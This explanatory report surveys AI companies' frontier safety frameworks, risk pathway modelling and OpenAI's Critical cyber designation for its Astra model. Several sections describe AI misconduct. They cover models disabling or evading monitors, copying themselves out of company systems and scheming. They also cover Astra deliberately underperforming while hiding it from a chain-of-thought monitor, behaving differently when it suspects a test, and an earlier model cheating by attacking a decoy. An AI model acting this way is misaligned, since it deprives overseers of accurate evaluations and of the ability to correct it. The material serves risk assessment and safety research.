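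Loss of control is hard to fit into criteria like these because nobody can say in much detail what an uncontrolled AI system would do. Many pathways pass through the same few failures of control, so Meta lists those failures as the catastrophic outcomes, whatever happens afterwards. It lists two, each with two threat scenarios.

In the first outcome, the company can no longer tell before deployment whether a model is safe. This could happen because AI speeds up AI development until new abilities appear faster than staff can evaluate them, or because a model behaves differently in tests than in use. In the second, the company can no longer monitor a model in operation. The model might disable or corrupt the monitors, or learn to behave in ways they don't detect. Meta separates sabotage from evasion because sabotage takes technical skill at interfering with the monitoring system, while evasion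 only requires the model to adjust its own output.

A little probability shows the appeal of this approach. Let *E* be the loss of the ability to evaluate models, *M* the loss of the ability to monitor them, and *O* a disaster that needs neither. Then:

P(catastrophe) ≤ P(*E*) + P(*M*) + P(*O*)

Meta can work on lowering the first two terms without knowing what the catastrophe would look like. The last term is the problem, because Meta says that "many" pathways, not all, share these failures, and it doesn't estimate how many avoid them.

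The approach also applies Meta's own criteria loosely, because a broken monitor harms nobody by itself and so isn't catastrophic in the ordinary sense. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow, since an AI system outside human control wouldn't always perform as intended. This seems reasonable for a very capable model with access to important systems, but much less so for a weak one.

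Meta lists two other failures of control as "emerging" because it can't yet assess them rigorously. One is loss of containment, in which a model copies itself out of the company's systems or acquires its own money and computing power. The other is loss of human oversight, in which staff come to depend on AI to supervise AI and their skills fade until they can no longer step in effectively when something goes wrong. Meta acknowledges that this could happen gradually, across society, without anyone intending it.

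### Slow harms and harms with many causes

The main objection to these lists is that they favour sudden harms that a company can trace to one model and measure in advance. In 2024, the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* compared the problem to climate change, where the damage comes from everyone's combined emissions. Harm to society from AI may likewise come from many systems interacting, and it could then occur even if every developer followed its own framework perfectly. The Federation supported the frameworks overall but thought promises by individual companies were poorly suited to this kind of risk. It also worried that they might make governments feel less need to act.

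The Frontier Model Forum has since acknowledged that a version of this problem affects even the listed risks. If a company asks only what its new model adds to what is already available, a series of small additions can go unnoticed, which the Forum calls "risk creep". For example, if each of twenty releases raised the yearly chance of some attack by 4%, and every company ignored increases below 10%, no company would act even though the chance would more than double (1.04²⁰ ≈ 2.19).

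A fixed baseline keeps earlier releases from making a new one look harmless. OpenAI's "net new" criterion uses one, comparing the outcome with what people could do without frontier AI, for example in 2021. Meta has improved on this point. In 2025 the Forum described Meta as counting other frontier models among the existing tools, but Meta's 2026 criterion leaves general-purpose AI out of the comparison.

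The companies reply that a list has to be short and testable to bind anyone. OpenAI described its 2023 categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and wanted to examine each in depth. The Forum adds that these frameworks can require a company to hold back a model or stop developing it. Such drastic measures make most sense for harms that arrive without warning and can't be reversed, since people have time to notice and respond to harms that develop slowly. For everything else, Meta points to its "other safety and integrity processes".

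Many of these omissions are reasonable. A company can't withhold a model because society might gradually come to rely too much on AI, at least not in a way an outsider could check. Release tests also reveal little about influence campaigns, which depend on who runs them and who sees them. Investigators who monitor real accounts are better placed to find these campaigns.

But the reply assumes that the other processes are strong enough to take over, and persuasion is the best test of that assumption. Until 2025, OpenAI would have had to hold back a model that reached a defined score for persuasion risk. The company has published no comparable limit in the Model Spec, its usage rules or the 2026 document. It moved the risk from a process that could stop a release to several that mostly can't. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling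 if companies gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems approached them. There is no evidence that OpenAI moved persuasion for that reason, but a short list of risks doesn't constrain a company much if the company can shorten it further.

The argument that slow harms leave time to respond works only if somebody is watching and can still act. In Meta's example of fading oversight, the harm is that people lose the ability to notice and correct problems, so it may be both slow and irremediable. Such a harm would meet Meta's fourth criterion as written, but Meta leaves it off the main list for lack of good tests.

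The reply hardly helps with harms that have many causes, because the other processes belong to the same company, and the Federation argued that no one company can deal with these harms alone. It wanted public policy to address what a company cannot.

Companies could do more about slow harms without giving up short, testable lists. Meta already tracks loss of control through a failure partway along the pathway, because it can't describe how the pathway ends. It could track weakening oversight the same way, by planting errors in AI-written work every few months and recording how many its staff find without AI help. If staff found fewer of the errors over time, that could trigger a response, as a capability threshold does now.

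## How a scenario is traced from model to harm and given a probability

Published scenarios, such as Meta's fraud scenario, are only outlines. To test a model against one, staff have to work out the steps between the model and the harm. To compare scenarios, they also need at least a rough idea of how likely each step is.

### The parts of a pathway

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the pathways for six risks as flowcharts, each running from a hazard through an event to a consequence. In the biological example, the hazard is a specialised AI design tool, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. In between, somebody builds and releases the tool, and a malicious actor uses it to design, produce and release the agent. Safeguards early in the chain can limit what the tool can do,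 and later ones can make a pandemic less likely or less severe.

The pathways for other risks have different shapes. The cyber pathway branches because a model with strong hacking skills could enable attacks in several areas, and the harm depends on the target. Gradual loss of control involves no attacker. AI becomes useful for most jobs and displaces workers, who can then no longer afford what they need to live and lose control over their own lives. The hazard is AI's usefulness, which few people would want to remove, so Chin expects most of the safeguards to come late in the pathway. Chin found it hard to identify the hazard and the event for a war that grows out of an AI race, since almost any incident could set it off. Each flowchart shows only one possible route, and none includes probabilities.

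The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) goes into more detail about attackers. It advises companies to specify who the attacker is, what weaknesses and techniques they use, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. Companies should also write down their assumptions, such as the skills, tools and money the attacker starts with. They then look for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attackers. Help from a model, and safeguards that withhold it, matter most at these steps.

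The table applies these parts to the fraud scenario. The division into steps and the list of defences are illustrative.

| Part | In the fraud scenario |
|---|---|
| Actor | A criminal group that already runs a scam centre |
| Steps | Build a network of fake accounts, win the trust of enough victims, move the money out of reach |
| Enabling capabilities | Running tens of thousands of accounts, keeping up long conversations, operating chains of financial accounts |
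| Bottleneck | Moving the money, which now takes a lot of manual work |
| Existing defences | Identity checks, platform moderation, banks' anti-money-laundering controls, the AI company's own monitoring |
| Harm | Significant financial loss |

The bottleneck depends on the assumptions. A group that already employs good money launderers might find winning people's trust harder than laundering money, and a model that could only launder money would then help it little.

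When the source of harm is the model itself, there is no criminal to describe, and the chain may start with an earlier model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) covers Google DeepMind's argument that a model was not capable of scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers describe "precursor pathways", in which a model now in use weakens the company's safety systems and a later model exploits the weakness. The first model might do this deliberately, or staff might come to rely on it too much. Either way, later harms become more likely and more severe because the defences that would have stopped them are gone. The reviewers advise outsiders to work out their own pathways and compare them with the developer's. This is good advice, because a safety argument that rests on a model lacking certain abilities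 fails if there is a route to harm that doesn't require them.

### The arithmetic

A pathway becomes an estimate when analysts attach a number to each part:

expected yearly harm = *N* × *p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₙ* × *S*

Here *N* is the number of attempts a year, *S* is the harm done by each success, and each *p* is the probability that a step succeeds, given that all the earlier steps succeeded. The condition matters because a group that can get thousands of fake accounts past identity checks is probably better organised than most, and so more likely than an average criminal to succeed in laundering the money.

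The following numbers for the fraud scenario are invented. Suppose that 20 groups could attempt the scam and each has a 10% chance of trying in a given year, which makes two attempts a year on average. The chances of success are 0.5 for building the network of accounts, 0.4 for winning enough victims' trust and 0.25 for moving the money. Each success costs the victims $1 billion. The expected loss is then:

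20 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 × $1 billion = $100 million a year

If a company releases a model that is good at moving money, and this raises the last probability to 0.5, the expected loss doubles. If the company also introduces a safeguard that halves the number of attempts, the expected loss returns to its original value.

| Case | Attempts a year | Accounts | Trust | Money | Expected yearly loss |
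|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | $100 million |
| Model | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | $200 million |
| Model and safeguard | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | $100 million |

Doubling any one of these factors doubles the result, but the least likely step is the bottleneck because its probability can rise the most. The chance of moving the money without the model is 0.25, so it could at most quadruple, while the chance of building the accounts could at most double. Once the model has raised the chance of moving the money to 0.5, winning trust becomes the least likely step, and a team that still watched only the money would miss the step with the most room to rise.

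The model can also change the number of attempts. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives a similar formula for misuse and warns that the probability of an attempt depends on the system and its controls. If better odds persuaded twice as many groups to try, the expected loss with the model and no safeguard would be $400 million, not $200 million. A safeguard could also look more effective than it is if the scammers it deterred switched to another company's model.

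*R-BED* has a separate formula for harm that occurs when nothing has failed, the possibility that motivates system-theoretic process analysis. This formula does not include a probability of failure, so a model can pass every reliability test and still have a high expected harm.

In this example, the average loss of $100 million a year comes from a $1 billion loss about once every ten years. The probability depends on whether the analyst counts one group's attempts or those of all 20. Any one group has a 0.5% chance of pulling off the scam in a given year, while the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 9.5% (1 − 0.995²⁰). *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the same difficulty in European law, where a system can seem low-risk if regulators assess single interactions and high-risk if they add up the harm across the population.

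The estimate is also very sensitive to errors in its inputs. Suppose the true probability of each step, with the model and no safeguard, could be half or double the figure in the table. The expected loss could then be as low as $25 million or as high as $1.6 billion, which is 64 times as much. If the number of attempts and the harm per success were equally uncertain, the highest estimate would be 1,024 times the lowest.

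### Where the numbers come from

Analysts mostly ask experts to estimate probabilities, because there is no long record of AI-enabled catastrophes to calculate them from. In a Delphi study, the experts answer separately, see the others' answers and reasons, and then answer again. Answering separately at first makes it harder for the most confident expert to sway everyone else's estimate. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses expert judgement successfully to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants, although its experts know far more about reactors than anyone knows about future AI.

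Delphi studies can cover a single step of an attack or nearly the whole range of AI risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked 272 experts how severe the harm from each of many AI risks might be over five years. The harms fell into ten areas, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. The researchers acknowledge that comparing harms across these areas takes difficult judgements, such as how many deaths are as bad as systematic voter suppression. Analysts who measure all harm in dollars avoid these judgements, but they leave out harms that have no price.

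Analysts can put the experts' answers into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and each arrow shows that one thing affects the probability of another. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends these networks because they can combine test results, incident data and expert opinion, and because analysts can update them with new evidence.

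Another invented example shows why the arrows matter. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be strong or weak at fraud. Each of the three steps has a 0.8 chance of success with a strong model and a 0.2 chance with a weak one. The average for each step is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.5³, or 0.125. But a model that is strong at one step is strong at all three, so the right answer is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, which is 0.26, more than twice as high. Now suppose the model passes a test that 90% of strong models and 30% of weak ones would pass. The chance that it is strong rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance that the whole scam succeeds rises to about 0.39.

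Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, that most current risk models still treat the steps as independent and that this is rarely justified. For example, a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Accounting for such links is difficult because the number of possible links grows quickly. Five quantities have 10 pairs that might be related, and ten have 45. Experts can't give sensible answers about all of them, which is a reason to keep the chain short.

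Analysts then combine the experts' ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from each factor's range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times to show which totals are common and which are rare. In the fraud example, suppose each step has a 90% chance of being within a factor of two of the estimate. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and 90% of the totals fall within a factor of about 3.3 (2 to the power √3) either way. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, instead of 64 times. But if the experts have underrated the model at every step, the errors don't cancel, and the simulation will make the answer look more certain than it is.

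### SaferAI's cyber models

The most detailed public attempt to do all this for AI comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) gives estimates for nine kinds of cyberattack, chosen by combining types of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from hobbyists to the most capable states, and the attacks include phishing, ransomware, sabotage of infrastructure and espionage.

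The researchers removed combinations that were unrealistic, that were too similar to others, or where they expected AI to make little difference. This was a reasonable way to save work, but it means the nine are not a representative sample of cyberattacks in general.

For each scenario, Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each would make in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They divided the attacks into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups what attackers do under 14 broad tactics. They first used crime statistics, case studies and reports from security companies to set a baseline for each scenario, in which AI gave attackers little or no help. A cybersecurity expert checked each baseline.

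They then asked how the numbers would change if attackers had AI that could solve particular test tasks. The tasks came from two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. This step is clever because a company could run the benchmarks on a new model and get a new estimate without asking the experts again. It is also rather fragile, because neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people that phishing depends on. The phishing estimates therefore rest on how well a model solves technical tasks.

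Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, then discuss them with the others and estimate again. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible numbers.

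With the best AI of October 2025, the expected yearly loss was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for phishing by amateurs. Losses were significantly higher still with an imagined AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks. The imagined AI is probably the more relevant case now, given OpenAI's "Critical" rating of Astra for cybersecurity.

In some scenarios the increase came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers, and in others from AI making attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor, partly because making more attempts would raise an attacker's risk of getting caught. A company that tested only whether its model made attacks more likely to succeed would therefore miss much of the danger.

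Expected losses fell in two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that the AI of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But at least part of the apparent fall came from the method. Murray and colleagues found that the baseline ranges included rare, very high values that pulled up the average, and the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges without them.

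Both simulated and human experts made estimates for the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total losses was in some cases more than ten times as large. If the humans were closer to the truth, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

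The human experts weren't always consistent either. One gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer however difficult the task was. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between disagreement and range width averaged 0.38, and ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

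The researchers also assumed that attackers could get around all of a model's safeguards and that defenders would not adapt. The first assumption means a company can't use the published estimates to judge its own safeguards, though Murray and colleagues say the company could add a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

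Other researchers have focused more on cost. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on SaferAI's method, describes work by Rodriguez and colleagues that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI. Rodriguez and colleagues counted a step as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the resources an attack needed, then measured how much AI reduced its cost. Costs are easier to observe than probabilities, but a cheaper attack does not always cause more harm.

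### How the numbers can mislead

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more likely, because whenever the detailed version happens, the simpler one happens too. People often think otherwise, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda as outspoken, bright and concerned with social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

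Professional forecasters did something similar. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of them how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations, and answered 0.47% on average. The estimate was more than three times as high with the invasion included, because the invasion supplied a reason for suspending relations.

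Preparedness staff write stories of this kind, with reasons included. "Criminals use AI to steal $1 billion" is at least as likely as "criminals use AI to steal $1 billion by recruiting people to lend out their bank accounts", but the second may worry a reader more. Estimating each step separately and multiplying helps, because every uncertain step lowers the product. If ten steps each have a 0.8 chance of succeeding, the chance that all ten succeed is 11%. Asking for counts instead of percentages may also help. When Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men had had heart attacks, and how many were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 25% of people gave a higher number for the second group, compared with 65% when the question asked for percentages.

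Multiplying can also make the answer too low. A written pathway usually follows one route, but criminals can try another if the first fails. Suppose the 0.25 chance of moving the money applies only to cryptocurrency, and that borrowed bank accounts and gift cards each offer an independent 0.25 chance. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.75³, or about 0.58. An analyst can therefore overestimate a written pathway because it is detailed, and also underestimate the routes nobody wrote down, as the mechanics did with the shortened fault trees.

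Many teams avoid exact probabilities and use a risk matrix, a grid that combines likelihood and harm ratings. *MATRA* (2026), a method for analysing the risks of AI agents, uses one with low, moderate and high ratings. When an attack has several necessary parts, *MATRA* assigns it the likelihood of the least likely part. This rule is simple but ignores the other parts. With the original fraud numbers, it would give 0.25, whereas the chance that all three steps succeed is 0.05.

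The grid itself can put risks in the wrong order. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Suppose a team rates yearly probabilities above 10% as high and those below 1% as low, and rates any loss above $1 billion as high. An 11% chance of losing $1.1 billion then gets the highest possible rating. A 0.9% chance of losing $100 billion gets a lower rating, even though its expected yearly loss is $900 million, compared with $121 million for the first risk.

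Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random guessing when the more harmful risks are also the less likely ones, which is roughly the situation preparedness teams face. More and wider bands would help. Murray, Barrett and colleagues mention a ten-level matrix for AI by Wisakanto and colleagues. Its bands each span a factor of ten, so it would probably at least separate a $1 billion loss from a $100 billion one.

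The most serious objection is that the inputs may be little more than guesses. Insurers can check their estimates of flood damage against records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, which haven't happened and which the work is meant to prevent. They also warn that small changes in the assumptions can change the results a great deal, and that a more detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy. Using AI in place of experts to estimate the danger adds another problem, because those systems are much like the ones being assessed.

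Ranges convey uncertainty better than single figures. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests giving a probability as 25% to 50%, rather than 40%, and telling decision-makers how strong the knowledge behind the range is. A regulator still has to choose which end of the range to act on. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes that it could use the upper end to be cautious or the lower end to avoid unnecessary rules. In the fraud example, where the range is $25 million to $1.6 billion and the limit is set at $500 million, a regulator using the upper end would block the model, while one using the lower end would allow it.

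### What a rough estimate is good for

Making even a poor estimate requires people to state their assumptions. Two colleagues might disagree about whether the fraud scenario is serious and have no way to settle it. If they write down their numbers, they may find that they disagree only about how hard it is to move the money, and they can ask someone at a bank. Murray and colleagues add that a prediction that uses a word like "significantly" is hard to prove wrong. But if analysts predict that damage will grow tenfold and the yearly figures don't change, something in the estimate clearly needs fixing.

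Comparisons also remain accurate despite errors that would make a total useless. Even if nobody knows whether there are 20 scam groups or 200, the model in the example doubles the expected loss. Jackson and colleagues make a related point about using several risk models at once. Two of them might give very different figures for yearly damage but agree on which safeguard would reduce it most, which may be enough for a company deciding what to build next.

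Even a comparison between steps is reliable only if their probabilities differ by more than the errors in the estimates. In the original example, moving the money looks like the bottleneck because its probability is 0.25, compared with 0.4 for winning trust. But if 0.4 were double the true value, winning trust would be the bottleneck, at 0.2. Analysts can check for this by changing one estimate at a time within its range and seeing whether the order changes. If it does, they know which estimate to improve first, and evaluators know which test would be most useful.

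Rough estimates are much less suitable for showing that a model is safe enough. American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, according to Murray, Barrett and colleagues. Engineers can work with this limit because they have tested parts and long records. Analysts whose estimates of a scam's annual cost range from $25 million to $1.6 billion have no comparable basis for promising that a model will stay below a limit.

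The Frontier Model Forum gives a similar reason for the industry's preference for capability thresholds. It accepts that risk thresholds would measure what companies care about, but considers them hard to apply reliably. That is a fair argument against approving a release based on a probability alone, but a weaker one against publishing estimates, since companies already judge likelihood and outsiders can't check those judgements unless they are published.

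*R-BED* offers a sensible compromise: evaluators record an upper bound on the residual risk or state that they can't give one, and never leave a blank that readers might take for zero. For most catastrophic scenarios, AI companies would probably have to say they can't give a bound. Their decision-makers would then at least know which risks they were accepting without an estimate.

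## How scenarios become tests, thresholds and safeguards

To turn a scenario into a test, staff work out what a model would have to be able to do for the scenario to happen, then test for that ability. If the model has it, they choose safeguards, judge how much risk remains and decide whether to release the model. The fullest public record of this process is for OpenAI's Astra, released in September 2026 after OpenAI concluded that it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

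### The links in the chain

OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each of its automated tests, which is a score chosen in advance to suggest that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Reaching that score isn't conclusive, because the Safety Advisory Group also considers how good the tests are and any other evidence.

If the group decides that the model has crossed the capability threshold, staff choose how to measure each safeguard and what result would be good enough. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or proposes stricter conditions. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which puts some pressure on the group to ask for less.

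The table follows one of OpenAI's scenarios for Astra through the chain, with one way each link could break.

| Link | In Astra's case | Who is responsible | How it could break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | An attacker uses Astra to build an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system | Threat modelers write it and the Safety Advisory Group approves it | Nobody thinks of the scenario |
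| Enabling capability | Finding unknown flaws in well-defended software and turning them into working attacks | Threat modelers and cybersecurity specialists | The attack turns out to need a different ability |
| Test | Attacks on a real browser and operating system in a laboratory | Evaluators and outside testers | The score reflects memory, or the model holds back |
| Threshold | "Critical" | The Safety Advisory Group | The evidence is mixed and the group reads it too generously |
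| Safeguard | Refusals, monitoring and restricted access | Safety and security teams | Attackers find a way around it |
| Residual risk | OpenAI judges that it has "sufficiently" minimised the risk | The Safety Advisory Group | Nobody can say how much risk that leaves |
| Release | General release, with the strongest cyber abilities restricted | OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee | Leaders give too much weight to a deadline or a rival |

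### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity in two ways. It can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) without human help, in many critical systems that defenders have hardened, or configured to resist attack. It can also reach the threshold by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

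On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. The finding was preliminary, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* pointed out, and Astra had not yet been designated Critical, but OpenAI tightened its controls anyway. It was right to act before it had proof, because a company that waits for proof of a dangerous ability has to develop the model without adequate protection in the meantime.

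The proof took 25 days. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to break into the browser. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had built a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page from affecting the rest of the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

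Irregular, an outside security firm that tests AI models, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

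The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's experts describe success against two. OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to justify keeping Astra below the threshold, but it designated Astra Critical on September 1. This is some evidence that the company took the threshold seriously, although it had already paid for most of the safeguards the designation required.

### What the designation changed

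The August finding's effects on development are hard to separate from those of the Hugging Face incident a few weeks earlier. OpenAI attributes a two-week pause in some of its training to the incident. The August finding led OpenAI to add further controls for Astra, including stronger isolation and encryption of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI also extended its monitoring requirement, which had covered only training and evaluations, to everything Astra did with tools inside the company.

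OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the monitoring works. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

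Many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold on August 18 because they didn't meet the new requirements. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until August 28.

Whether this satisfied the 2025 framework is debatable. OpenAI had committed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra but continued the parts that met its new controls. Two weeks before it designated Astra, it was still describing the framework update as future work. If the new controls were the Critical standard, as OpenAI could argue, then it was writing that standard while developing the first model that had to meet it, which the update was presumably meant to prevent.

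For the release, OpenAI planned for malicious users and a misaligned Astra. The company's catastrophic cybersecurity scenarios included the self-spreading attack in the table, disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each scenario, staff assessed whether Astra reduced the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker would need.

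To limit misuse, OpenAI mainly changed who could use which abilities. The standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack on a known flaw, while Daybreak Blue, a version for vetted security professionals, completed 92%. Most users therefore got a model that was much less useful to an attacker than the one OpenAI had tested. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could also slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

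The refusals are only one layer of the defence, and they can fail. In tests with prompts written to trick it, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. This is why OpenAI also tests how well the model holds up against attackers who keep trying. One answer is rarely enough for a catastrophe, though, and the other layers might stop the attacker or close the account.

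OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to the public's use of Astra to guard against the model being misaligned. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor can miss misbehaviour, and that harm can occur before it steps in because it runs alongside Astra and doesn't approve each action first. For some requests from developers' own software, the monitoring system can raise an alert but can't pause the model.

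The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation, and the leadership based its decision, on an internal Safeguards Report. The system card includes a public summary of that report. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after the designation and 27 days after the first warning. It concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but didn't give a probability or explain what level of risk would have been too high. Outsiders can therefore check many of the individual measurements, but not the overall judgement OpenAI drew from them.

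### When a test is a poor stand-in for its scenario

Social scientists distinguish a test's reliability (whether it gives consistent results) from its validity (whether it measures what people care about). In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) applied this distinction to AI companies' frameworks and argued that the limits of red teaming could undermine the validity of their safety assessments. Automated tests have the same problem, and Astra's system card contains several good examples.

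One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws to turn into working attacks on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra scored 100%, but in one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled from another year. OpenAI thinks the score may be too high because Astra's training data included old flaws, so it built a second version with 20 flaws that became public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor. This matters a good deal for the scenario because an attacker needs a flaw that nobody has fixed to break into a fully updated system.

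Refusals can distort a score in the other direction. A 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge has an indicative threshold of 80%, based on experts' answers. Astra scored 63%, but it declined to answer some questions fully because OpenAI had trained it not to help with dangerous biology. If those answers count as correct, its score is 90%. OpenAI uses the higher figure, which is sensible because an attacker who gets past the refusals could use whatever knowledge the model has.

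Test designers can also give away hints about the answer by accident. In a protein design test, OpenAI asked models to pick out the protein that would bind to a target from five candidates, without telling them that exactly one was right. Some early versions of Astra worked this out from a label containing "single_true" in the test software. OpenAI has retired the test.

OpenAI deliberately tests for Critical biological ability indirectly, because testers can't ask a model to design a dangerous new virus and then build it to see if it works. Instead, they ask it, for example, to predict which mutations will appear in a virus that infects bacteria. OpenAI admits that thresholds for these tasks are difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts for its three newest tests. Astra scored below the threshold on all of them, but it is unclear how far below a score must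 be to rule out the scenario.

All of these tests assume that the model is trying to do well. To see whether it could detect a model that wasn't, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, though it had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming in secret. There is no sign that Astra does this unless told to, but a clean result from the monitor is weak evidence that a low score reflects Astra's real ability.

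A model may also behave better when it thinks someone is testing it. OpenAI built a test in which the model faces very hard hacking tasks and can cheat by attacking a decoy system nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of cases and Astra in none. In a separate simulation based on employees' real coding tasks, however, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 8.8% of cases, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that finding no failures in such tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

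Some failures appear only when a model is in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when some employees used a model built for very long tasks, it misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests based on what had happened, and then restored access for a limited group. A small internal trial can therefore serve as a test, provided that the model can't do much damage during it.

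### A test in a real laboratory

OpenAI's High threshold in biology is based on a scenario in which a novice uses a model to create a known threat. The company thinks one of the main bottlenecks is practical skill, such as working out why an experiment has failed. Its automated tests approximate this with written questions. On one set of 322 virology questions, Astra scored 56%, while 36 expert virologists had averaged 22%. Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treats the model as High as a precaution.

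In these tests, however, the model answers questions and no novice does any laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic code.

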